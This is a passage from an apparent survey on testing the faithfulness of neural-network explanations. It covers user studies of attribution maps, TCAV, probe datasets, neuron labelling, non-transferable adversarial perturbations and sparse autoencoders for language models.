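Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested whether explanations affect *perceived model accuracy*, which is how accurate people think a model is, not how accurate people are themselves.

Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest. A third of the students saw no explanations, a third saw "strong" ones (red boxes around features such as eyes, ears and paws), and a third saw "weak" ones (boxes around background or indistinct patches of fur). Each of the six combinations of accuracy and explanation had about ten students. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed on which were meaningful.

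The students then saw 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each correctly. The share of "yes" answers served as an indirect estimate of the system's accuracy. Finally, they estimated its accuracy directly as a percentage.

Students who had seen weak explanations underestimated the system's accuracy. On the indirect measure, their estimates were significantly lower than those of students who had seen strong explanations (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001). The type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in the error. On the direct measure it accounted for 13%, and only the difference between weak and no explanations was significant. Strong explanations did not make the system seem more accurate than no explanations did.

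No classifier produced the labels, so neither set of boxes could be faithful or unfaithful to a model. Nourani and colleagues point out that a real model might well rely on a patch of grass. In that case the weak explanation would be the faithful one, and it would lead people to underestimate an accurate model. This kind of test measures how people react to explanations that look unreasonable, whether or not they are faithful, so it cannot validate an explanation.

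### Decisions with the model's answer in view

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes a randomised trial with 1,058 people that included explanations known to be false. Participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph, usually after seeing a model's guess. Some also saw an attribution map. The map came from the model that had made the guess, from a different model trained on photographs altered so that the background's brightness depended on the person's age, or from a random process that put blobs near the edge of the picture, away from the face.

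| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and map from the same model | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and map from the other model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's guess helped participants, but none of the maps significantly changed their error. The maps also did not significantly change trust, which Chu and colleagues measured as the distance between a participant's guess and the model's. Some participants noticed problems with the explanations, and one complained that they were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But even the random maps got an average rating above the middle of the scale.

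The trial does not rule out moderate effects. Its confidence intervals include the possibility that random maps pushed guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, and that genuine maps pulled them up to 1.08 years closer. The task also gave people little reason to use the map, because they could see the face and the model's guess. Adebayo and colleagues found something similar in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), where 54 people failed to identify defective models from attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

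In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In some of them, participants saw one prediction of a bird's species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not use what they knew about birds. When the explanation was a Grad-CAM heatmap, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For three other methods, they accepted between 53.6% and 62.8% of the incorrect predictions.

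Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. Since nobody judged predictions without an explanation, the participants may have assumed that models are usually right. Their confidence in a prediction also had almost no correlation with its overlap score, which measures how well the heatmap covered the object.

### Predicting what the model will do

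In Colin and colleagues' study, participants went through three rounds, each with five training pictures and seven test pictures. The training pictures came with the model's label and, for most participants, an attribution map. The test pictures came with neither, and participants had to predict the model's label. Hiding the map during the test matters because its shape could otherwise reveal the label, as the single pixels chosen by L2X revealed the digit.

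The measure of an explanation method's usefulness after K training pictures is

Utility-K = P( ψ_K(x) = f(x) ) / P( ψ_0(x) = f(x) )

Here f(x) is the model's label for picture x, ψ_K(x) is the prediction of a person who trained with explanations, and ψ_0(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on the same pictures without explanations. The formula does not use the true label, so a person also gets credit for predicting the model's mistakes.

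The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another told apart the leaves of two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the shares of correct predictions in the last round:

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
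|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's utility in this round was 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. Across all three rounds, three of the six methods tested were significantly better than no map on this task, and three were significantly better on the leaf task, but none helped with the foxes.

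The second row is the most relevant to validation. Its maps mark whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the model, so they are false as explanations. They did not help people predict the model's behavior on any task. This prediction test clearly separated them from Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, by 23 percentage points, but the gap on the leaves was only two points.

The choice of test pictures may account for some of that difference. The model misclassified half of the husky and wolf pictures, so a person who simply recognised the animals would do no better than chance at predicting its answers. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge of the leaves, because they expected participants to have none. But participants could learn to tell the leaves apart during the study, and if the model was usually right, they could then predict its answers without knowing how it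 worked.

The model again misclassified half the fox pictures, and the maps still did not help. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps marked places that look alike in both species, without showing what the model responded to there. The methods scored about as well on a deletion test for the fox task as for the other tasks. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, but the test is too crude to prove that the useful maps were less faithful.

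HIVE contains a clearer example of a faithful explanation that people could not use. BagNet is a classifier that makes a heatmap for each class and chooses the class whose heatmap values have the highest total, so the heatmaps cannot misrepresent how it chose. Kim and colleagues showed people the heatmaps for four bird species and asked which species the model had predicted, which only required them to find the map with the most red. They were right 50.4% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. A low score in a prediction test can therefore mean that people could not read a faithful explanation.

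### Mistakes that people do not expect

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) compared unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 network confidently mislabelled with ordinary photographs that it labelled correctly or incorrectly. For each of 89 pictures, 160 people chose which of two labels the network had given. If the network was wrong, the options were its label and the true one.

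The participants were in four equal groups. One saw no explanations, one saw attribution maps, one saw example pictures from both categories, and one saw maps and examples. The researchers fitted a regression to the answers. For a typical participant and category, its coefficients correspond to roughly these shares of correct predictions:

| Picture | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
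| Ordinary, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Without explanations, people mostly predicted the true label, so they were almost perfect when the network was right and much worse than chance when it was wrong. Folke and colleagues infer that people assume a classifier sees what they see. Maps weakened this assumption where it was false, with little loss of accuracy where it was true. But even with maps, people only reached chance on the adversarial photographs, so they could not reliably tell from the maps what the network had seen.

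### Does a more correct explanation help?

In all these studies, the explanation methods differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only correctness. They drew jagged random curves of 200 points and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points long at a random position. The random curves already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the added one without help.

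A heatmap supposedly showed which part of the curve an AI had used. It covered the added peak or valley exactly for one group, while for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. The 200 participants predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Predictions that were right | Participants who named the rule |
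|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drops from 100% to 70% and to 55% were significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A prediction test with about 50 people per group may therefore miss a moderately wrong explanation.

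Individual results were more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got above 75%. How well people thought they understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they predicted its labels. In the group with 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did barely better than guessing.

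Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a different pattern and two described none. The other 11 may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words, or learned a habit that worked without understanding why. Either way, a person's correct predictions do not validate the explanation they then give.

This study also used no real model, and its imaginary AI was always right. Baer and colleagues note that a correct explanation was therefore right about both the AI and the task, so the study could not show how people respond when an explanation is right about one but wrong about the other.

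### Choosing inputs on which explanations disagree

A prediction can count against an explanation only if a rival explanation predicts something else. Suppose a model gives one of two labels, and two explanations predict different labels on a share *d* of the test inputs. On a share *q* of those inputs, the model does what the first explanation predicts. Then someone who applies the first explanation perfectly will beat someone who applies the second by

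d(2q − 1)

On all other inputs they make the same prediction, so they are either both right or both wrong. If *d* is zero, their scores are equal, no matter how false one of the explanations is.

The baseline an explanation most often has to beat is the assumption that the model is right. The classifier in the first cat example uses only the hidden pattern. Someone who predicts its answers from the ears will be right 86% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who knows nothing about the classifier and always predicts the true label. Their predictions differ only on the 10% of pictures where the ears are misleading, such as a cat with its ears hidden. The classifier agrees with the ears on 5% of those pictures, so the accuracy of predicting from the ears minus that of predicting the true label is 0.10 × (2 × 0.05 − 1) = −0.09.

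About two of 20 randomly chosen test pictures would be relevant to the question. If researchers tested people only on pictures with misleading ears, the two predictors would score 5% and 95%, and the explanation would fail at once. Researchers could choose such pictures without knowing anything about the hidden pattern.

A random sample can even reverse a result. Suppose a network is right on 90% of ordinary pictures and people predict its labels at the rates found in the study by Folke and colleagues. People without explanations would predict 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90% of its labels, and people with maps would predict 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 44%, also about 90%. Before rounding, the score with maps is slightly lower, although maps raise people's accuracy on the network's mistakes from 27% to 44%. At these rates, maps would improve the overall score only if the network were wrong on more than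 about 14% of pictures.

Including pictures that the model misclassifies, as Colin and colleagues did, is a practical way to make a test more informative. These pictures help distinguish an explanation from the assumption that the model is right, but may not distinguish it from rival explanations. If every wolf that the model recognises stands in snow under a pale sky, "it uses the snow" and "it uses the sky" predict the same labels, even when the model is wrong. To tell them apart, researchers would need pictures with snow or a pale sky, but not both.

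Hidden features make this harder. Suppose the ears mislead on 10% of pictures, and the pattern in the cat pictures misleads on half of those and no others. On pictures with misleading ears, a classifier that follows only the pattern would agree with the ears half of the time. It would appear to rely partly on the ears, although it ignores them. Researchers who couldn't detect the pattern would have to go back to removing the ears and checking whether the output changes.

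## Categories and features from outside the training data

Explaining a network in human terms usually requires categories that its training data did not label. For example, a network can learn to recognise zebras from pictures labelled "zebra" in which nobody has labelled the stripes. To test whether the network uses stripes, a researcher must supply that category, normally as a set of example pictures, and the network may turn out not to use it. A network can also respond to a pattern that predicts nothing in the data. Explaining that response would mean describing something that has no human name and no connection to the task.

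### Testing a concept with examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a widely used method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". (This is Been Kim, not the Kim who led HIVE.) To test whether stripes matter for zebras, it works like this:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
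2. Run them all through the network and record the activations of one layer, which are the outputs of its units.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance in that direction.
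5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, h is the function that turns them into the zebra score, and ∇h is its gradient. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues refit the classifier with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. With hundreds of runs, a small difference can be significant, so a concept can pass even if it matters very little. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, instead plots each score against the average score of random directions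 in the same layer.

TCAV needs only a few examples and no retraining. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that "arms" mattered more than other concepts for the class "dumbbell". They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm scored high for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would want to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

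#### Captions of known reliability

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on different versions of this set. In one version every caption was right, in another a random word replaced every caption, and in the other two random words replaced only some of the captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly.

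For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption, and reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed this pattern.

The TCAV caption experiment is good evidence because a caption is one of the few things an experimenter can remove cleanly. However, the concept "picture" covers everything in the photograph, including any pattern that people cannot see. The experiment shows that TCAV can distinguish a cab from the word "cab", which is much easier than distinguishing a cab's visible shape from a hidden pattern that occurs with it.

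The researchers also showed attribution maps for two of these networks to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants chose the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. However, they did not see the TCAV scores, so the study compares participants' reading of the maps with the researchers' own reading of the scores.

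### A perfect score for an unused concept

This example shows how TCAV can support a false explanation. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, e for visible ears and p for a hidden pattern, and the cat score equals p, so it doesn't depend on ears. In the concept pictures e is always 1, and in the random pictures it is always 0. Because real cats tend to have both ears and the pattern, the average of p is higher by some amount q in the concept pictures.

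The simplest separating direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, which is proportional to (1, q). The gradient of the cat score is (0, 1). Therefore

S = q / √(1 + q²)

which is positive for every picture whenever q is above zero. The TCAV score for ears is 1, the highest possible, and it would be 1 even if q were only 0.05. The score counts only the sign of S, so a slight association between ears and pattern has the same effect as a strong one. Kim and colleagues mention that one could take the size of S into account. That would help when q is 0.05, but when q is 1, S is still 0.71.

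Refitting with 500 new sets of random pictures would not reveal the mistake, because every refit uses the same concept pictures, which contain the pattern. The test guards against directions that depend on the choice of random pictures. Exposing the mistake would require concept pictures in which the pattern is no more common than elsewhere, so that q and S would both be zero.

### The same network with two probe datasets

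A *probe dataset* is the set of examples used to find concepts in a model. It usually differs from the training data, because few training sets have labels for concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained the same ResNet18 network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 pictures from the Pascal dataset.

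Their simplest method fits a formula that predicts the network's answer from the concepts that people have labelled in each picture. These are the concepts with the largest weights for four scenes:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
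| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The network is the same in both columns, so the difference between them must come from the pictures and their labels. Yet a reader who saw only the ADE20k column would probably find it convincing. This method measures only agreement between concepts and outputs, so it has the same weakness as the ear-detector comparison.

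Methods that analyze a network's internal units had the same problem. NetDissect compares the places where a unit is active with the places where people have outlined each concept, and names the unit after the best match. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names depending on whether the outlines came from ADE20k or Pascal. Unit 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such units respond to both concepts, and found that the match with the other dataset's concept was usually below NetDissect's threshold.

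The TCAV comparison covered the directions for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between a concept's two directions was only about 0.08. If each direction were a shared part plus an unrelated remainder, the shared part would make up about 8% of its squared length. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

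Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions, not the resulting TCAV scores, so the two datasets might still have led to similar conclusions about some classes. But the result shows that two directions can both detect a concept well and have almost nothing else in common. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures.

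They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. This makes sense if the explanation is meant to cover the inputs the network normally receives, but it also keeps together any features that occurred together in training. In the ears example, a probe dataset just like the training data would keep q above zero and give the false explanation a perfect score every time. Separating two such features requires pictures in which they don't occur together.

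### Concepts that networks and people struggle with

An explanation such as "it recognised the bathroom by the toilet" suggests that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether such concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers to predict the concepts from an existing network's features and measured performance by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The concepts scored lower, with a median of 7.6% compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. In a collection of bird pictures, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

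For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, a method called IBD gave the greatest weight to toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All five were harder to learn than "bathroom". The researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

The comparison is a little unfair to the concepts, because the scene classifier learned its classes by adjusting the whole network, while the concept detectors were only linear classifiers on features learned for another purpose. A network could also use a crude toilet detector that works on some bathrooms and fails elsewhere. Still, if the best available detector for a concept often fails, the explanation "it saw a toilet" will be false for many of the pictures it is supposed to explain.

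People also have to apply the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave each of 125 participants either a concept list, in one of three lengths, or a version with example pictures. Participants with a list marked which concepts each picture contained, and a formula turned their marks into scores for four possible scenes. The researchers used only pictures for which marking every concept correctly would have given the network's answer.

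| What participants saw | Median time per picture | Share of concepts present that they recognised | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example pictures per scene | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the concept lists, about a third of the predictions were wrong only because people missed concepts or marked ones that were absent. Every word on the lists was ordinary, so an explanation made up entirely of familiar categories can still be hard to use.

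The researchers put the upper limit at 32 concepts, while NetDissect draws on 1,197. They based the limit mainly on participants' stated preferences. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Participants were not asked to mark 64 concepts, but recognition had already fallen to 57% at 32, so they would probably have done poorly with longer lists.

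### Features borrowed from another network

A second network can supply the categories instead of human labellers. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because people find images of its features easier to recognise. The paper's method, Barlow, runs the pictures through this robust network and records the activations in its second-to-last layer. It then builds a small decision tree that uses these activations to predict when the inspected network will make a mistake.

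One of the robust network's features seems to respond to buckles. An ordinary ResNet-50 missed 30.9% of the purses in its training pictures. It missed 41.8% when the buckle feature was weak, and these cases made up 64.1% of all the missed purses. These figures imply that about 47% of the purses had a weak buckle feature and that the ResNet-50 missed only about 21% of the others. Of the pictures that the ResNet-50 called a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog, 20.9% were something else. This rose to 31.8% when a feature for dog collars was weak.

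The borrowed features were fairly easy to understand. In a study with 312 crowd workers, average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3 for more than 800 of 1,200 features. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners examined two groups of pictures each, and ten could describe the features in both. The practitioners, however, were inspecting the robust network using its own features.

Singla and colleagues say that when the features come from a different network than the one being inspected, they may be attributes of the data and need not be part of the inspected network's internal representation. They also describe their analysis as correlational. For example, purses without a visible buckle may be photographed from behind, or may be soft bags that are hard to recognise for other reasons. The finding that the network does worse on purses without buckles is still well supported, and useful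 to an engineer choosing new training pictures. Whether the network relies on buckles is a further question, which someone could test by erasing the buckle from purses that the network gets right.

Borrowing also restricts what the explanation can contain. If the ordinary network uses a non-robust feature that the robust one lacks, that feature cannot appear in the decision tree. The explanation will be in recognisable terms because the researchers took its features from the robust network, even if the ordinary network relies mostly on others.

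### Does the feature mean what its name says?

A feature that people call "buckle" may respond to something else that buckles often have. In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) describe how one might check whether such a name is accurate. They cite an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which attribution maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" marked almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog. The husky map makes a viewer think of a dog's face, but the flute map makes that reading doubtful.

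In their procedure, a person first states what an explanation seems to mean, for example that the map highlights the animal's tail. Two questions follow:

- Does every input that produces a similar explanation fit that description?
- Does every input that fits the description produce a similar explanation?

There is a *semantic match* if both answers are yes. Cinà and colleagues argue that this is rarely in doubt for medical records, where an input such as systolic blood pressure has an agreed meaning. A single pixel has no such meaning, so people have to interpret patterns in images. The proposal is conceptual, includes no experiments, and does not specify how similar two explanations must be.

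A simulation shows why both questions are necessary. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulated a unit that is active on 5% of pictures and a concept that occurs in 0.1% of them. The unit is active on 90% of the pictures that show the concept. But by their figures, only 1.8% of the pictures that activate the unit show the concept, so naming the unit after the concept would be wrong for the rest. The two still agree on 95.1% of all pictures, because the unit is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. Someone who checked only the overall agreement, or only pictures that show the concept, would accept the name.

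A feature can be given the wrong name and still count as a semantic match. If a certain texture appears near every animal with a tail in the test pictures, a unit that responds to the texture will satisfy both questions for "tail". The match also concerns only what the feature means, and for a heatmap on an image, Cinà and colleagues' procedure would not establish whether the output depends on that feature.

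### Responses that the data do not support

In the cases so far, the network might have used a real feature that the explainer misnamed. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a case where there may be no correct name for what the network used. The useful non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues predict the true label and affect many networks, whereas Nakkiran looked for perturbations that work on only one network.

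He trained a ResNet18 called f on CIFAR-10, and ten more networks f_i that differed only in their random starting points. An ordinary attack changes a picture x to make f give a chosen wrong label t. Nakkiran minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y)

where L is the loss, y is the true label and the average runs over the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one.

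He then tried the altered pictures on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment by labelling every altered picture with the next class in the list and training another new network on the result. The attacks limited either the change to each pixel or the total change.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | New network trained on the pictures: true labels | New network trained on the pictures: shifted labels |
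|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit on total | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary test pictures. After training on Nakkiran's pictures, the new network gave the true label less than 3% of the time, well below chance, and the shifted label more than 70% of the time. It had learned the visible content and attached the wrong class to it, as one would expect if it learned nothing about the target class from the perturbations.

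The second term in the formula complicates this a little. It may have added hidden features of the *true* class while keeping the ten networks on the right label. These features would help stop the attack from transferring and help a new network learn the shifted labels. The perturbations might then contain some features of the target class that other features outweigh. Even so, whatever makes f output "t" has almost no such effect on a network with the same design and training data.

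Ilyas and colleagues replied that Nakkiran's dataset fits their earlier finding that models learn less from perturbations that transfer less. Ordinary attacks in his experiments often transferred, and he had to add a loss term to find ones that didn't. His examples therefore show that such responses exist and are easy to find with a deliberate search, but not that they often determine how a model labels an ordinary picture.

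#### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also showed how such a response can arise in a task with no hidden feature to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. Ten percent of the labels are wrong. Average brightness separates the two kinds of picture perfectly, and a linear classifier that uses it would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel.

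He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it gave the assigned label for 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its prediction on almost any new picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. His explanation is that the network learned the right boundary early and then had to bend it sharply to fit the mislabelled pictures.

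#### What would an explanation name?

Suppose this network labels a white square "white", then labels it "black" after the tiny change. Brightness can't explain the difference, because the square's average brightness has moved by at most 0.01, while white and black squares are about 2 apart. The change also hasn't added a faint trace of blackness that other classifiers would detect.

A faithful explanation could give the exact direction of the change and the network's response to it. The direction counts as a feature, but the only reason to single it out is that this network responds to it. People could not apply it by looking, and they would learn nothing about squares from it.

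Another possible answer is that the network bent its decision boundary to fit wrong labels. This is easy to understand, and a network whose training was stopped early was robust, which supports it. It explains how the response arose, which helps someone who wants to prevent it, but not what in this particular picture triggered it. That may be enough for many purposes. Someone who asks why a classifier called a dog an aeroplane could reasonably accept that this network has an accidental sensitivity that other networks do not share. This is also easy to test by training more networks.

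An explanation should avoid naming what the model saw after its output, as in "it saw something aeroplane-like". That could be partly true for an ordinary attack, but the evidence is against it for Nakkiran's attack.

Concept scores may at least show that a network has classified an image without its usual reason for choosing that class. Kim and colleagues made a network classify a picture of random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence. The distribution of its TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras, and they suggest that such differences could serve as a warning. The scores would not identify what the network had responded to, however, because TCAV can test only the concepts that someone supplies.

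### When an outside category can be validated

An explanation can be true even if it uses a category that doesn't come from the training data. A network can learn to use stripes without seeing the label "striped". The failures described above suggest three conditions for such an explanation: the model's internal activity tracks the category, changing the category changes the output, and both results hold across probe datasets.

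#### The category is detectable in the model

A network cannot be using stripes if nothing inside it distinguishes striped from plain pictures. The usual evidence that it does distinguish them is the accuracy of a probe, the linear classifier that supplies the concept direction. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that this evidence is weak. For each of 148 concepts, they trained a probe on the activations of a ResNet-50. They then collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as showing the concept, and trained a second probe to pick out pictures like these.

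The second probe was trained without examples of the concept but still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Images generated from the "car" direction showed stretches of road and vegetation.

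Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. The similarity of the two probes is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the pictures for the second probe were ones that the first had scored highly. The second would partly recover the first one's direction whatever it represented, even if the first were a pure car detector with some random errors. But the roads and vegetation suggest a real problem, and high accuracy can't rule it out unless the test pictures include cars without roads and roads without cars.

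#### Changing it changes the output

A network can contain information that its output does not depend on, as with the disease classifier whose features predicted race. In the caption experiment, the researchers tested for dependence directly by removing the captions and measuring accuracy. TCAV's score is a less direct test because it predicts the effect of a tiny step inside the network, along a direction that may include things other than the concept.

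With that caveat, the scores can be sensible. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the concept "dog" on all 1,000 of the network's classes, including well over 100 dog breeds. A step towards "dog" raised a dog breed's score about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Concepts generally become easier to detect in later layers, but several late layers showed no clear effect for dogs. Someone who tested only one of those layers might have concluded that the dog concept was irrelevant to classifying dogs.

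Nicolson identifies three properties of concept directions that can alter TCAV scores. A direction may have no counterpart with the same effect in another layer, it may mix related concepts, and it may depend on where the concept appears in the picture. The thesis recommends testing several layers, checking how related concepts overlap, and plotting how the direction varies with position. These checks can reveal a bad direction, but they do not replace changing the picture.

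#### The result holds across probe datasets

The disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal shows why one dataset is not enough. Yan and colleagues address this concern with a statistical guarantee. For a label chosen by its agreement with a unit, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

agreement of the chosen label ≥ agreement of the best label − 2r

When agreement is measured by plain accuracy, r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n ), where m is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of pictures. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, 2r is about 0.046, so the chosen label is at most about 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the best one on the list.

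The guarantee applies to new pictures from the same source as the probe dataset. It also compares the label only with others on the list, so a unit that responds to a pattern with no name will still get whichever wrong label fits best. Yan and colleagues call a label faithful if it closely matches the unit's activity. Here, such a match counts only as evidence of detectability, because the model's output may not depend on the unit.

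The stability test draws 100 new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and names the unit again each time. In the reported examples, NetDissect's names varied less than those of CLIP-Dissect, which also produced abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The test reveals names that depend on a few images. But if dogs appear in 0.5% of the original images, they will appear in roughly 0.5% of every resample, not in the 12% found in Pascal. A name could therefore be perfectly stable in this test and still change with another dataset.

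Testing an explanation on different collections of pictures helps only if the relevant features don't occur together in all of them. In the ears example, a second probe dataset in which the pattern was no more common among pictures with ears than among pictures without them would have reduced the TCAV score from 1 to 0. If the pattern accompanied ears in every collection, the score would stay at 1 and the explanation would appear to hold everywhere. Nicolson's artificial pictures avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how often, for example, a red shape is also a triangle. Experimenters using photographs can't control how often a pattern appears with another feature if they don't know about the pattern.

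## Labels for features inside language models

Whereas TCAV starts from a human concept, researchers who study language models, which predict the next piece of a text, often work in the opposite direction. They let an algorithm find features in the model's internal activity, then have a second language model name them. If a feature gets the label "dates", a reader will probably take the label to mean three things:

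- The feature is active when the text contains a date, and not otherwise.
- The feature affects what the model writes.
- It does so in the way the label suggests, for example by helping the model give the right year.

Most automatic scores test only whether a label predicts when the feature is active. A feature could track dates perfectly even if nothing later in the network depended on it, or it could affect the output in a way unrelated to dates, such as by making a closing bracket more likely.

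### Splitting the activity into features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer holds a list of numbers for every token. Because of superposition, the overlapping storage described earlier, a single number in the list rarely stands for one thing. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, small network that rewrites the list as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at once:

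f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here x is the model's list of numbers, f is the list of feature values, and x̂ is the approximation of x rebuilt from f. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to reduce both the difference between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total of the feature values. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps only the k largest feature values for each token.

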